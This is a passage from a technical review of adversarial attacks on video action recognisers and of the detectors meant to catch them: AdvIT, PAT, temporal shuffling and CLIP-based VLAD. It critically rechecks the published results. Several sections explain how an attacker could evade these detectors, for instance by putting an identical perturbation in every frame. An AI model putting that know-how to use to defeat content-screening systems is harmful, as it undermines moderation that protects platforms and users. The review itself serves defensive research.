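| 0.25 | 70% | 62% | 66% | 266 |

Four of the eight rows are impossible with 500 clean videos, even allowing for rounding. The row for 0.175 is possible, but it would mean the detector flagged 83% of the clean videos and 88% of the attacked ones, hardly better than flagging at random. Flagging all 1,500 videos would have given 67% precision, 100% recall and an F1 score of 80%, higher than the detector's 77%.

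The figures would make sense if the test set held equal numbers of clean and attacked videos. Flagging every video would then score only 67%, so on this more favourable reading the detector does pick up a real difference between clean and attacked videos. However, its false positive rate at 0.175 would still be about 41%.

The threshold that separates dense from sparse attacks has a similar problem. At 0.3, the detector recognised 75% of dense attacks, with 58% precision. The test used 500 sparse and 500 dense videos, so the detector must have labelled about 272 of the sparse ones (54%) as dense. Jia and colleagues chose this threshold for its F1 score of 65%, but labelling every attacked video as dense would have given 67%. Neither set of results supports their claim that simple thresholds separate clean, sparse and dense videos.

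### Using the detector to choose a repair

Jia and colleagues use the detection result to decide how to repair a video before classifying it. For a sparse attack, the software divides each altered frame into patches, finds the most similar patch in an earlier clean frame, and rebuilds the frame from those matches plus a coarsely rounded correction for what has changed. A dense attack leaves no clean frames to use, so a separate network, ComDefend, compresses and reconstructs each frame to remove the perturbation.

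Each repair worked better against the attack it was meant for. Rebuilding frames from their neighbours raised the LSTM-based network's accuracy on sparsely attacked videos from 31% to 64%, while ComDefend raised it to 55%. On C3D under the dense attack, ComDefend raised accuracy from 59% to 73%, but rebuilding from neighbours made no difference.

The combined test used 500 clean, 500 sparsely attacked and 500 densely attacked videos. Accuracy was 26% without a defence and 48% when the detector selected the repair. The LSTM-based network labels 78% of clean videos correctly, so if every attack succeeded, it would give 390 correct answers in 1,500, which matches the 26%.

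Detection accounts for little of the 22-point gain. Applying ComDefend to every video, clean or not, gave 44%, and rebuilding every video from neighbouring frames gave 41%, so the detector added 4 points to the better of the two. Its false alarms did little harm here because a clean video rebuilt from its own frames usually keeps its label (accuracy on clean videos fell only from 78% to 76%). They would do far more harm if an operator blocked or manually reviewed every flagged video.

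### Rebuilding a frame from earlier ones

In *AdvIT*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019) compare each frame with a prediction of what it should look like. The prediction depends on optical flow, an estimate of how far each point has moved between frames. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) shows, for example, that in a video of someone juggling a football, the flow captures the moving player and ball but very little of the room behind them.

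Flow algorithms generally assume that a point keeps its brightness as it moves, as *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024) explains. If a bright spot is at column 40 in one frame and column 43 in the next, the algorithm infers that the spot moved three pixels to the right. AdvIT uses FlowNet, a neural network that estimates such a movement $(\Delta u,\Delta v)$ for every pixel.

AdvIT then warps the earlier frame, which means moving its pixels along the flow, to produce a pseudo frame:

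$$\hat x_t(u,v)=x_{t-i}(u-\Delta u,\ v-\Delta v).$$

The pseudo frame shows roughly the same scene as the real frame $x_t$, but all its colours come from the earlier frame $x_{t-i}$. An attacker who alters only $x_t$ can affect the estimated movement, but not the colours. Before warping, AdvIT adds a little random noise to the flow, so an attacker who knows about the detector can't predict the pseudo frame exactly.

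Finally, AdvIT runs the classifier on both versions and measures how much the outputs differ. It can repeat this with several earlier frames and combine the results. Lo (2021) notes in *Adversarial Attacks & Defenses in Video* that the method requires no training, unlike detectors that learn from examples of attacks.

The pseudo frames are not very accurate. In the segmentation tests, their typical error was 0.045 when AdvIT used one earlier frame. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 11 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is more than an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could change any value. The method can still work because warping errors aren't computed to mislead the classifier. When Xiao and colleagues added more noise to the flow, the error rose to 0.16, but AdvIT still separated clean from attacked frames perfectly in segmentation.

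### How AdvIT compares outputs in action recognition

These tests apply Wei and colleagues' sparse attack to a recurrent network like theirs, with Inception V2 as the frame encoder. The LSTM gives each frame one raw score per action, and the average over all frames determines the label.

Here AdvIT judges the whole clip. It replaces all $N$ frames with pseudo frames, runs the recogniser again, and joins the scores from all frames into one long list. With 40 frames and 101 actions, that list has 4,040 entries. Softmax turns the list for the real clip into a distribution $P$ and the list for the pseudo clip into a distribution $Q$, and AdvIT measures the distance between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions:

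$$D=\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{Q_j}+\sum_j Q_j\log\frac{Q_j}{P_j}.$$

Suppose a clip has two frames and two possible actions, and the recogniser gives each clean frame a score of 4 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. An attack on the second frame swaps its two scores, and the pseudo frame restores them, so $D$ is about 3.9. If the clip is clean and warping only lowers one score from 4 to 3.8, $D$ is about 0.01. Unlike the exception index, $D$ depends on how strongly the outputs differ, and it can still be large when a run of altered frames has the same wrong label.

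Altering consecutive frames can make an attack harder for AdvIT to detect. If the attacker alters frames 1 to 8 and AdvIT builds each pseudo frame by moving the pixels of the frame just before it, the pseudo versions of frames 2 to 8 all come from altered frames. AdvIT can then detect the attack in those frames only if moving the pixels stops the perturbation from working.

### AdvIT's results depend on the task

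The abstract of *AdvIT* claims a detection rate above 95% across four tasks, one of which is action recognition. The near-perfect results in the paper's supplement belong to the other three, and they are AUCs:

| Task | AUC, one earlier frame | AUC, five earlier frames |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation | 100% | 100% |
| Human pose estimation | 98% to 100% | 100% |
| Object detection | 97% to 100% | 100% |

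The ranges cover different attack targets and include tests with both clean and attacked earlier frames. Stronger perturbations were harder to detect. In object detection with one earlier frame, the AUC was 98.3% for changes of up to 2 out of 255 and 83.5% for changes of up to 32. Using five earlier frames raised the AUC for the larger changes to about 95%. Perhaps warping removes less of the strong perturbations on the earlier frames, though Xiao and colleagues don't test this explanation.

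Segmentation gives AdvIT many more outputs to compare than action recognition does. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and one of the attacks changed the labels so that they spelled out "ICCV 2019" across the picture. When the network produces an ordinary map of the scene from the pseudo frame, the two outputs disagree at a large share of the pixels. An action recogniser produces only one set of scores per frame or per clip, so an AUC of 100% in segmentation is weak evidence of how well AdvIT would do in action recognition.

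In *PAT*, Thakur and Li list an AUC of 97% for AdvIT on action recognition, using UCF-101 under the sparse attack, but give no figure for a dense attack. In the same comparison, they list an AUC of 77% for Jia and colleagues' detector, which is the same as that detector's F1 score and may not be an AUC. Thakur and Li therefore seem to have copied published figures instead of rerunning the older detectors. If so, the 97% probably comes from Xiao and colleagues' own test on the recurrent network that the sparse attack was designed for.

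### Attacks that move with the picture

*Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (Song, Cong and colleagues, 2024) tested AdvIT on two convolutional action recognisers, C3D and I3D, using three attack methods, two of which also have a targeted version. StyleFool repaints a video in the colours and textures of another image, then refines it with PGD. U3D adds one smooth, computer-generated noise pattern to many videos, here with a budget of 8/255. Geo-Trap is a query-based attack that shapes its perturbations with geometric transformations. The test included only videos that the recogniser labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

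The table shows the percentage of attacked videos that AdvIT flagged.

| Attack | C3D, UCF-101 | C3D, HMDB-51 | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleFool, untargeted | 31.2 | 25.0 | 13.7 | 18.6 |
| StyleFool, targeted | 17.5 | 15.4 | 15.5 | 13.9 |
| U3D, untargeted | 12.0 | 15.9 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Geo-Trap, untargeted | 19.7 | 10.5 | 19.7 | 9.2 |
| Geo-Trap, targeted | 16.7 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 9.8 |

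Across all 3,911 attacked videos, the detection rate was about 15%. The false positive rate was 3.2% on UCF-101 and 4.1% on HMDB-51. A detection rate at one threshold isn't directly comparable with an AUC. But as a rough guide, if the scores of clean and attacked videos followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 97% would catch about 80% of attacks at these false positive rates. The gap between 80% and 15% is too large for the choice of threshold to explain.

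Compared with the other test, Song and colleagues used different attacks, a different flow estimator (SpyNet), and recognisers that process blocks of frames together. They also ran AdvIT as a baseline for their own defence, so they had little reason to tune it. But *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (2024) also reports that AdvIT performs poorly under many attacks, in tests on Kinetics-400.

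Song and colleagues blame missed detections on attacks that keep neighbouring frames consistent with one another. The warping step would explain this. Where the background is still, the flow is close to zero, so warping copies the earlier frame's perturbation to the same place in the pseudo frame. If the attacker uses the same pattern on both frames, the real and pseudo frames then carry the same perturbation, and their outputs agree on the wrong action.

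The noise that AdvIT adds to the flow helps only against fine patterns. If a perturbation alternates between +8 and −8 from one pixel to the next, shifting it by one pixel reverses every sign. If a smooth pattern takes 20 pixels to go from +8 to −8, the same shift changes each pixel by less than 1. U3D's noise is smooth, and StyleFool's repainted colours move with the objects in the scene.

An attacker can also move the perturbation deliberately. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* proposes this to stop face detectors from finding faces that someone could use in a deepfake. Its method computes a perturbation for one frame and carries it to the neighbouring frames along the optical flow, on the assumption that it will still work there. AdvIT builds its pseudo frames by essentially the same operation, so where the assumption holds, a pseudo frame built from an attacked frame contains a working perturbation.

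AdvIT is also slow for a detector that has to check every upload. Song and colleagues measured 434 milliseconds per video with AdvIT and 6 milliseconds without it, using C3D on UCF-101. Xiao and colleagues describe AdvIT's running time of 0.03 to 0.4 seconds as real-time, but a frame of 25-frame-per-second video lasts 0.04 seconds.

### When unaltered frames disagree

Both detectors treat inconsistency as a sign of tampering, but some unaltered videos are also inconsistent, and a cut between shots affects the two detectors differently. If the first five of ten frames show archery and the last five show golf, every frame still has a neighbour with the same label, so the exception index is zero. AdvIT, however, cannot build a good pseudo frame for the first frame after the cut, because nothing in the earlier shot corresponds to it. If it uses three earlier frames, each of the next two frames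 also has at least one bad pseudo frame.

Fast movement makes the flow harder to estimate and uncovers parts of the scene. When a person steps aside, no earlier frame contains the pixels needed to rebuild the wall behind them. Lighting changes break the assumption that points keep their brightness. If a lamp comes on, the pseudo frame still has the colours of the darker room. A detector that tolerates ordinary lighting changes may therefore miss a mild version of the flickering attack by Pony and colleagues.

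Predicted labels can change between frames even when nothing visible happens. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time* (Shankar, 2021) tested more than 40 image classifiers on sets of similar video frames. Under a deliberately strict measure, small natural differences between the frames lowered median accuracy by 16% on one dataset and 10% on another. Shandilya and colleagues' frame-by-frame test showed the same kind of instability in CLIP.

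A rough calculation shows how much of this the exception index can tolerate. Suppose a network mislabels each clean frame with probability $q$, independently of the others, and never gives two neighbouring frames the same wrong label. Every mislabelled frame is then an exception, and so is every correctly labelled frame with a mislabelled one on each side, which gives an average index of

$$q+(1-q)q^2 .$$

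This reaches 0.175 when $q$ is about 15%. Plain CLIP mislabelled 38% of the clean UCF-101 frames in Kim and Um's test, which would put the average clean video at about 0.47, well inside the range for a dense attack. Real errors tend to come in runs, because neighbouring frames look alike and often receive the same wrong label, so the true figure should be much lower. How much lower depends on how the errors are distributed within each video, which can't be determined from overall accuracy. Anyone using the index with CLIP would first have to measure it on clean videos and choose new thresholds.

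## Can pixel differences or a change of frame order reveal an attack?

Pixel differences and a change of frame order can both reveal an attack if the perturbation varies from one frame to the next. PAT (Pseudo-Adversarial Training), a detector from 2022, subtracts neighbouring frames to make the perturbation stand out. It never uses the recogniser's output, so unstable labels on clean frames don't affect it. Temporal shuffling reorders the frames, which changes the label of an attacked video more often than that of a clean one. A perturbation that is identical in every frame should evade both methods.

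### Transition frames

For each frame $x_t$, Thakur and Li compute what they call a transition frame, the average of the two neighbouring frames minus the frame itself:

$$x_t^{tr}=\frac{x_{t-1}+x_{t+1}}{2}-x_t .$$

Suppose a pixel has the values 100, 102 and 104 in three consecutive frames. The average of the outer two is 102, so the transition value is 0. If an attacker adds 4 to the middle frame, the transition value becomes −4. If the attacker adds 4 to all three frames, the values are 104, 106 and 108, and the transition value is 0 again.

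A still background therefore disappears from the transition frame, and so does any steady change in brightness. The outlines of moving objects remain, along with whatever part of the perturbation doesn't cancel. One altered frame also affects the transition frames on either side. In the example, adding 4 to a single frame changes three consecutive transition values by +2, −4 and +2. A perturbation that alternates between +4 and −4 doubles in strength, because it changes the transition values by 8.

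Movement can produce much larger transition values than an attack. If the edge of a bright object reaches a pixel in the third frame, the pixel's values over the three frames might be 50, 50 and 200, which gives a transition value of 75. With a budget of 8, a perturbation can change a transition value by at most 16. A simple threshold on pixel values would flag ordinary movement, so PAT uses a small convolutional network that learns to tell outlines from perturbations.

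### Training on noise instead of attacks

The network needs examples of clean and attacked frames, but training on one known attack might leave it unable to recognise others. Thakur and Li therefore use Gaussian noise in place of real attacks. They compute transition frames from clean videos, add the noise to copies of them, and train the network to separate the noisy copies from the originals.

The software picks a new standard deviation for the noise, at random between 0.0001 and 0.05, for every frame in every round of training. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the upper limit is about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale, somewhat more than the usual perturbation budget of 8. Thakur and Li found that noise below 0.0001 had no significant effect and that noise above 0.05 obscured the picture.

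PAT flags a video if the network flags at least three of its frames. A lower threshold produced more false alarms, and a higher one missed more attacks. If the network wrongly flagged each clean frame with the same probability, independently of the others, a 1% error rate per frame would cause false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean 40-frame videos, and a 5% error rate on about 32%.

A likely side effect of this training is false alarms on clean but grainy videos. The network learns to treat fine random noise as a sign of an attack, and footage shot in poor light also contains such noise. An operator would need to measure the false positive rate on the cameras and file formats in use.

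### How well PAT did on UCF-101 and Jester

The tests used the sparse attack by Wei and colleagues and the dense attack that Li and colleagues designed for video streams. On UCF-101, the recogniser was a ResNet-152 image network followed by an LSTM, with 91.09% accuracy on clean videos. On Jester, it was a version of C3D, with 90.33% accuracy.

| Dataset | Attack | Frame detection | Video detection |
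|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | Sparse, 9 of 40 frames | 83.62% | 92.86% |
| UCF-101 | Dense, all 40 frames | 83.46% | 88.25% |
| Jester | Sparse, 4 of 16 frames | 75.9% | 80.7% |

PAT seems to detect most dense attacks easily and to overlook the rest almost completely, so lowering the three-frame threshold wouldn't help much. If it flagged 83% of the frames in every densely attacked video, it would flag about 33 frames out of 40 and miss almost no videos. But it missed 11.75% of the videos, flagging at most two frames in each. If the two rates cover only attacked frames and videos, these missed videos account for at least two thirds of all the missed frames.

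Jester is harder for PAT, perhaps because a moving hand leaves a strong outline in the transition frames. The clips are also short. With only four altered frames, the network has to flag three of them, or reach three by also flagging neighbouring frames, whose transition frames contain half of the perturbation. Thakur and Li give no result for a dense attack on Jester.

On UCF-101, PAT, which is trained on noise, had an AUC of 97.6% for the sparse attack, 94.1% for the dense attack and 94.2% for both together. When Thakur and Li trained the same network on real attacks instead, its AUC rose to 99.8% for the dense attack but fell to 93.4% for the sparse one. It is unclear why training on noise worked better for the sparse attack.

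The combined figure adds little information. When two attacks are tested against the same clean videos, the AUC for their mixture is the weighted average of their separate AUCs. Since 94.2% is so close to 94.1%, densely attacked videos must have made up nearly all of the mixture, unless the tests used different clean videos.

Thakur and Li also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows the frame detection rate on UCF-101.

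| Input to the network | Noise in training | Sparse attack | Dense attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | varying | 52.31% | 51.12% |
| Transition frames | fixed at 0.0001 | 63.98% | 49.6% |
| Transition frames | fixed at 0.01 | 80.12% | 64.65% |
| Transition frames | varying | 83.62% | 83.46% |

The network did barely better than chance on ordinary frames. Thakur and Li attribute this to colour, texture and background hiding the perturbation. Even with neighbouring frames subtracted, the dense attack remained hard to detect until the noise varied during training.

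PAT took 0.01 seconds per video on an Nvidia Titan Xp. It analyses only the pixels, so it could run in front of a CLIP-based video classifier without changing either. But a classifier that takes eight frames from a ten-second clip leaves more than a second between them, and too much can move in that time for the subtraction to remove the scene. The detector would have to use each selected frame's original neighbours in the file.

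### Perturbations that cancel out

A pattern that is the same in every frame cancels out in a transition frame, just as it does when a detector subtracts one frame from the next. PAT's network therefore receives the same input from the attacked video as from the clean one, except in pixels near 0 or 255. This follows from the formula, but Thakur and Li did not test an unchanging pattern.

Attacks that add the same pattern to every frame work on some recognisers. Li and colleagues restricted their dense attack to one pattern for all 16 frames, and C3D misclassified 87.58% of the UCF-101 clips they wanted it to get wrong. On Jester, the attack with the same restriction succeeded on "sliding hand right" 84.64% of the time. FeatureFool, Tang and colleagues' query-free attack, also copies one pattern to every frame.

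The dense attack that PAT detected was probably close to this case. Li and colleagues noticed that the frames of their perturbation look alike when the target is a UCF-101 action but vary much more on Jester. PAT must have relied on the small differences that remained between frames. This may be why the dense attack was so much harder to detect than the sparse one when the training noise had a fixed strength. It also suggests that an attacker could gain a lot by removing those differences, with little loss.

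A perturbation that changes at a steady rate cancels too. If the attacker adds 2, 4 and 6 to three consecutive frames, the transition value doesn't change. The flickering attack by Pony and colleagues comes close to exploiting this by accident, because it penalises $\delta_{t+1}-2\delta_t+\delta_{t-1}$ to make the flicker less noticeable. That quantity is twice what the perturbation adds to a transition frame. An attacker who knows about PAT could add the same penalty to PGD and search for a perturbation that fools the recogniser while leaving the transition frames almost unchanged.

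### What shuffling does to clean videos

In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first asked how much action recognisers depend on motion in clean videos. They took ten Kinetics-400 videos per class and kept the 1,900 that I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN and X3D all labelled correctly, so accuracy was 100% before any change.

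The first test replaced every frame of a video with copies of a single frame, which removes all motion. The four models still labelled 62% to 69% of these videos correctly. Putting the frames in random order reduced accuracy less than freezing them, even when the frames could move anywhere in the clip. Shuffling the rows of pixels within each frame reduced accuracy far more.

Three examples show why some videos keep their labels better than others when their frames are shuffled. A video of someone riding on a horse farm kept its label under all 100 random frame orders, because both the farm and the horse suggest the action. A video of someone getting a tattoo, in which only the tattoo machine indicates the action, was somewhat less stable. A video of someone eating chips in front of a plain wooden wall often lost its correct label.

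A small artificial dataset gave the same result under controlled conditions. It had eight classes, and each video showed an object moving across a background. When only the direction of movement identified the class, a network trained on these videos was right 28.7% of the time after a full shuffle, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Some information about direction probably survives because short runs of frames end up in the right order by chance. For instance, the order 2, 3, 4, 1, 5 still contains a correct run of three.

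The 1,900 videos are probably easier than average, since more than half of the original 4,000 failed the selection. Videos that only some of the models can label may depend more on motion, and shuffling could change their labels more often.

### What shuffling does to perturbations

Hwang and colleagues then attacked the same videos with 30 rounds of I-FGSM and a perturbation budget of 4/255. To test whether the perturbation on a frame depends on its position, they froze the attacked videos as well. Each copy keeps the frame's perturbation, but only one is in the frame's original position. The table gives the accuracy of each model.

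| Model | Attacked video | Frozen attacked video | Frozen clean video |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| SlowFast | 2.3% | 60.4% | 69.4% |
| ir-CSN | 8.3% | 52.9% | 62.3% |
| X3D | 1.8% | 45.9% | 67.4% |

Moving the perturbations removed most of their effect on the first three models. On X3D, a perturbation computed for one frame also works fairly well on nearby frames, so the attack remained more effective.

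The defence based on this result moves short groups of frames. For each position in the new clip, the software randomly picks a starting frame from the $h_1$ positions on either side, but never the original position, and copies $h_2$ consecutive frames. With $h_1=4$ and $h_2=3$, position 10 may start with any frame from 6 to 14 except 10. If the software picks 14, frames 14 to 16 become frames 10 to 12. Some frames may appear twice and others not at all. The recogniser classifies ten such versions, and the software combines the results.

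The table shows accuracy with the defence in place. In the last column, the attacker knows about the shuffling and uses expectation over transformation (EOT) to find a perturbation that works on average over many random changes.

| Model | Clean | I-FGSM | Flickering | One-frame attack | EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 94.1% | 82.8% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 95.4% | 94.8% |
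| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 70.3% | 71.2% | 86.5% | 74.3% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 37.6% | 73.3% | 48.3% | 52.2% |

Shuffling almost completely undid the I-FGSM attack on I3D, which had reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 0.3%. It helped X3D much less, even though Hwang and colleagues chose $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately for each model and let X3D's frames move up to 16 positions. Combining shuffling with random pixel noise raised X3D's accuracy under I-FGSM to 70.9%, but lowered its accuracy on clean videos to 83.9%.

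The results under EOT don't show that shuffling withstands an adaptive attack. On all four models, the attack designed around the defence did worse than plain I-FGSM, which ignores it. An attacker who knows about the shuffling could still use I-FGSM, so a well-run adaptive attack should do at least as well. Hwang and colleagues suggest that there are too many frame orders for EOT to cover. That may explain why this version failed, but an attacker doesn't need to cover them all if the perturbation is the same in every frame.

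### One pattern in every frame

Shuffling the frames does not disrupt a perturbation that is identical in every frame. Hwang and colleagues computed such perturbations with I-FGSM to test how much an attack depends on variation over time. They were somewhat weaker than an ordinary dense attack, but without shuffling they still fooled I3D on 82.1% of the videos, SlowFast on 72.5%, ir-CSN on 73.4% and X3D on 91.7%.

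Tang and colleagues tested FeatureFool against temporal shuffling. It fooled C3D and I3D on 70% to 74% of videos from UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400 before shuffling, and on 62% to 66% after it. In the same test, the success rate of the attack with scrolling bullet-screen comments, whose perturbation does change over time, fell from 70–76% to 46–52%.

Each figure comes from 100 videos, so the small drop for FeatureFool could be partly due to chance. The rates after shuffling also include videos that the recogniser would mislabel even without an attack, because of the new order. Even so, the much larger drop for the scrolling comments fits the idea that shuffling works mainly against perturbations that vary over time.

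### From a defence to a detector

*Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* uses frame shuffling to detect attacks. It runs the recogniser on the original video and on a shuffled copy. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which AdvIT also uses.

Suppose a clean clip gets 95% for "archery" and 5% for "golf swing", and shuffling the frames changes this to 90% and 10%. The score, measured in one direction only, is about 0.02. An attacked version of the clip gets 10% for "archery" and 90% for "golf swing", but shuffling weakens the perturbation and changes this to 80% and 20%. The score is now about 1.15, so the detector flags the video.

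The method fails if an attacked video keeps its wrong label after shuffling, as many FeatureFool videos would, or if a clean video loses its correct one. Both failures seem to be common, since the detector's AUC on Kinetics-400 ranged from 0.211 to 0.988 depending on the attack and the recogniser.

Shuffling therefore suits datasets where the scenery identifies the action. A swimming pool is still recognizable when the frames are out of order, so a change of label on a UCF-101 clip is a useful warning. In Jester, shuffling a clean clip of "zooming in with two fingers" removes what distinguishes it from "zooming out with two fingers", so its label may well change without any attack. If shuffling changes the labels of both clean and attacked videos, the score can't separate them. This should be less of a problem for PAT, which depends on how smoothly the pixels change rather than on the meaning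 of the frame order.

### Classifiers that ignore frame order

Shuffling the frames may not reveal attacks on a CLIP-based video classifier. ViFi-CLIP averages its frame vectors, so it gives the same probabilities for the original and shuffled videos, and the score is zero for every video, clean or attacked. Shuffling would not weaken an attack on this model either. Hwang and colleagues' version of shuffling could change the average slightly, but only because it repeats some frames and drops others.

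X-CLIP lets frames exchange information, but their order seems to have little effect on its scores either. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) reports a mean similarity score of 0.2429 for 168 UCF-101 clips in their original order and 0.2430 after shuffling. In the invented archery clip, an attacker had to close a gap of 0.03 to change the label, which is several hundred times the difference between these means. Larger changes in individual clips could cancel out in the mean, and none of the videos were attacked. But if shuffling affects attacked clips as little as clean ones, comparing X-CLIP's predictions before and after shuffling would reveal very little.

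### Comparing frames with a clean reference set

A pattern that is the same in every frame disappears when a detector compares the frames with one another, but not when it compares them with frames from other videos that are known to be clean. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of this second kind, tested on images. The detector uses features from the classifier's second-to-last layer to test whether a set of new inputs differs statistically from a clean reference set.

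One of its two measures is how widely the features are spread:

$$V=E\big[\ell(f(x),f(x))\big]-E\big[\ell(f(x),f(x'))\big].$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the features of an input $x$, $x'$ is another input from the same set, and $\ell$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical features. If the average similarity between two inputs is 0.8 in the reference set and 0.6 in the new set, the spreads are 0.2 and 0.4. The second measure compares how much the features vary when random noise is added to the inputs, on the theory that adversarial inputs are less stable.

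To decide whether a difference is large enough to matter, USAD mixes the reference set with the new inputs, splits them at random many times, and calculates the difference for each split. It raises an alarm if the original difference is larger than, say, 95% of the random ones. This limits false alarms to about 5% when the new inputs come from the same source as the reference set.

The tests of USAD used still images from datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With a budget of 4/255, USAD detected the attack almost every time, even when the new set held only ten images. Zhou and colleagues point out that harmless differences between the new set and the reference set can also trigger the test. Frames from one video resemble one another far more than frames from many videos do, so even a clean clip might trigger the test if the reference set is varied.

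## Can CLIP detect an attack on another action recogniser?

CLIP can often detect an attack on another action recogniser if the attack leaves CLIP's own output mostly unchanged. If a recogniser labels a clip "golf swing" while CLIP assigns most of its probability to "archery" for the same frames, at least one of them is wrong, and an attack is one possible reason. Furkan Mumcu and Yasin Yilmaz introduced a detector based on this idea, VLAD (Vision-Language Attack Detection), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*. On Kinetics-400, the better of its two versions had an average AUC of 0.911 across four attacks on four recognisers. The recognisers were not built from CLIP, and the attacks did not try to change CLIP's output.

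### From 32 frames to one score

VLAD runs alongside the recogniser and needs only output probabilities from it. The software picks 32 evenly spaced frames from the video, and CLIP computes the similarity of each frame to each action label (400 labels for Kinetics). VLAD averages each label's similarities over the frames, then applies softmax to turn the averages into probabilities $p_c$.

If $p_a$ stands for the recogniser's probabilities, the detection score is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions:

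$$\alpha=\frac12\Big[D_{KL}(p_a\Vert p_c)+D_{KL}(p_c\Vert p_a)\Big]=\frac12\sum_k (p_{a,k}-p_{c,k})\ln\frac{p_{a,k}}{p_{c,k}} .$$

Each label $k$ adds one term to the sum on the right. The term is zero if the label's two probabilities are equal, and large if they are far apart in both difference and ratio.

The operator sets the threshold at a percentile of the scores from a set of clean videos. With 6,200 clean videos and the 95th percentile, about 310 scores lie above the threshold, so about 5% of new clean videos of the same kind should cause a false alarm. VLAD requires no attacked videos or network training.

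VLAD flags whole videos and can't identify the altered frames. Keeping the 32 frames' similarities separate instead of averaging them wouldn't solve this, because the recogniser gives only one label per clip. If that label is wrong, CLIP's output on the clean frames won't match it either. Averaging also discards the order of the frames, so CLIP's probabilities would be the same if the video ran backwards.

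An advantage of VLAD over PAT is that it doesn't depend on differences between frames. A pattern that is identical in every frame cancels out in PAT's transition frames, but it can still make the recogniser's label differ from CLIP's output. If the attacker alters only one frame, at least 31 of the 32 frames that CLIP processes are clean.

The paper's formula for $p_c$ has no temperature, so anyone reimplementing VLAD has to choose one. Suppose a video's average similarity is 0.28 to the correct label and 0.20 to each of the other 399. Applying softmax directly to these similarities gives the correct label a probability of 0.27%, barely above the 0.25% it would get if all labels were equally likely. Dividing the similarities by a temperature of 0.01 first, as in the earlier examples of CLIP's classification, raises this to 88%.

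### An example with three actions

For example, CLIP might give a video of archery probabilities of 0.10 for "golf swing", 0.80 for "archery" and 0.10 for "playing violin", the three possible labels. The table shows the score for three possible outputs of the recogniser. VLAD-1 uses the recogniser's probabilities as they are, and VLAD-2 uses only the predicted label.

| Recogniser's output | Probabilities | VLAD-1 score | VLAD-2 score |
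|---|---|---|---|
| Clean video, right label | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.04 | 1.17 |
| Strong attack | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.94 | 7.05 |
| Weak attack | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.46 | 7.05 |

Under the strong attack, "archery" adds 1.04 to the VLAD-1 score and "golf swing" adds 0.88. The weak attack changes the label just as effectively but keeps the recogniser's probabilities closer to CLIP's. With a threshold of 0.5, VLAD-1 would detect the strong attack but miss the weak one.

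VLAD-2 replaces the recogniser's probabilities with 1 for the predicted label and 0 for all others. The probabilities for both attacks then become (1, 0, 0), and the attacks have the same score.

The zeros cause a problem, because $D_{KL}(p_c\Vert p_a)$ divides by the recogniser's probabilities. The score would be infinite for practically every video, clean or attacked. An implementation has to replace the zeros with some small number $\epsilon$ or leave out those terms, and the paper doesn't specify which. If it replaces them, the score is approximately

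$$\alpha\approx\frac12\Big[-\ln c+(1-c)\ln\frac1\epsilon-H(p_c)\Big],$$

where $c$ is CLIP's probability for the label that the recogniser chose. The entropy $H(p_c)$ is larger the more evenly CLIP spreads its probability over the labels. For a given video, VLAD-2 therefore depends only on how probable the recogniser's label is according to CLIP.

The table uses one millionth for $\epsilon$. With one thousandth, the attacked video would score about 3.9 and the clean one about 0.5. The attacked video would still score higher, but a threshold computed with one value of $\epsilon$ can't be used with another.

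### The Kinetics-400 test

For each recogniser, Mumcu and Yilmaz randomly chose 7,700 to 8,000 Kinetics-400 videos that it labelled correctly, with 3 to 20 from each class. They used 80% of these to set the threshold. The test set contained the other 20%, about 1,550 videos, in clean form and after each attack. Every attack made the recogniser mislabel the video.

CSN, SlowFast and X3D are convolutional networks, and MViT is a transformer. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, both applied to every frame, plus the one-frame and flickering attacks. The test also included AdvIT, which compares the recogniser's output on real frames with its output on frames rebuilt from earlier ones, and a detector that compares the recogniser's output before and after the frames are shuffled. The table gives the AUCs, and its third column gives the average probability that the recogniser assigned to its wrong label.

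| Attack | Recogniser | Wrong label's probability | AdvIT | Shuffling | VLAD-1 | VLAD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | CSN | 0.94 | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.967 | 0.937 |
| PGD | SlowFast | 0.92 | 0.970 | 0.211 | 0.977 | 0.952 |
| PGD | MViT | 0.99 | 0.936 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.934 |
| PGD | X3D | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.762 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| FGSM | CSN | 0.38 | 0.429 | 0.620 | 0.824 | 0.895 |
| FGSM | SlowFast | 0.23 | 0.513 | 0.400 | 0.870 | 0.933 |
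| FGSM | MViT | 0.58 | 0.384 | 0.920 | 0.759 | 0.837 |
| FGSM | X3D | 0.66 | 0.466 | 0.495 | 0.776 | 0.951 |
| One frame | CSN | 0.42 | 0.370 | 0.694 | 0.680 | 0.904 |
| One frame | SlowFast | 0.12 | 0.451 | 0.495 | 0.797 | 0.935 |
| One frame | MViT | 0.73 | 0.570 | 0.907 | 0.719 | 0.876 |
| One frame | X3D | 0.67 | 0.581 | 0.505 | 0.572 | 0.926 |
| Flickering | CSN | 0.06 | 0.252 | 0.629 | 0.548 | 0.883 |
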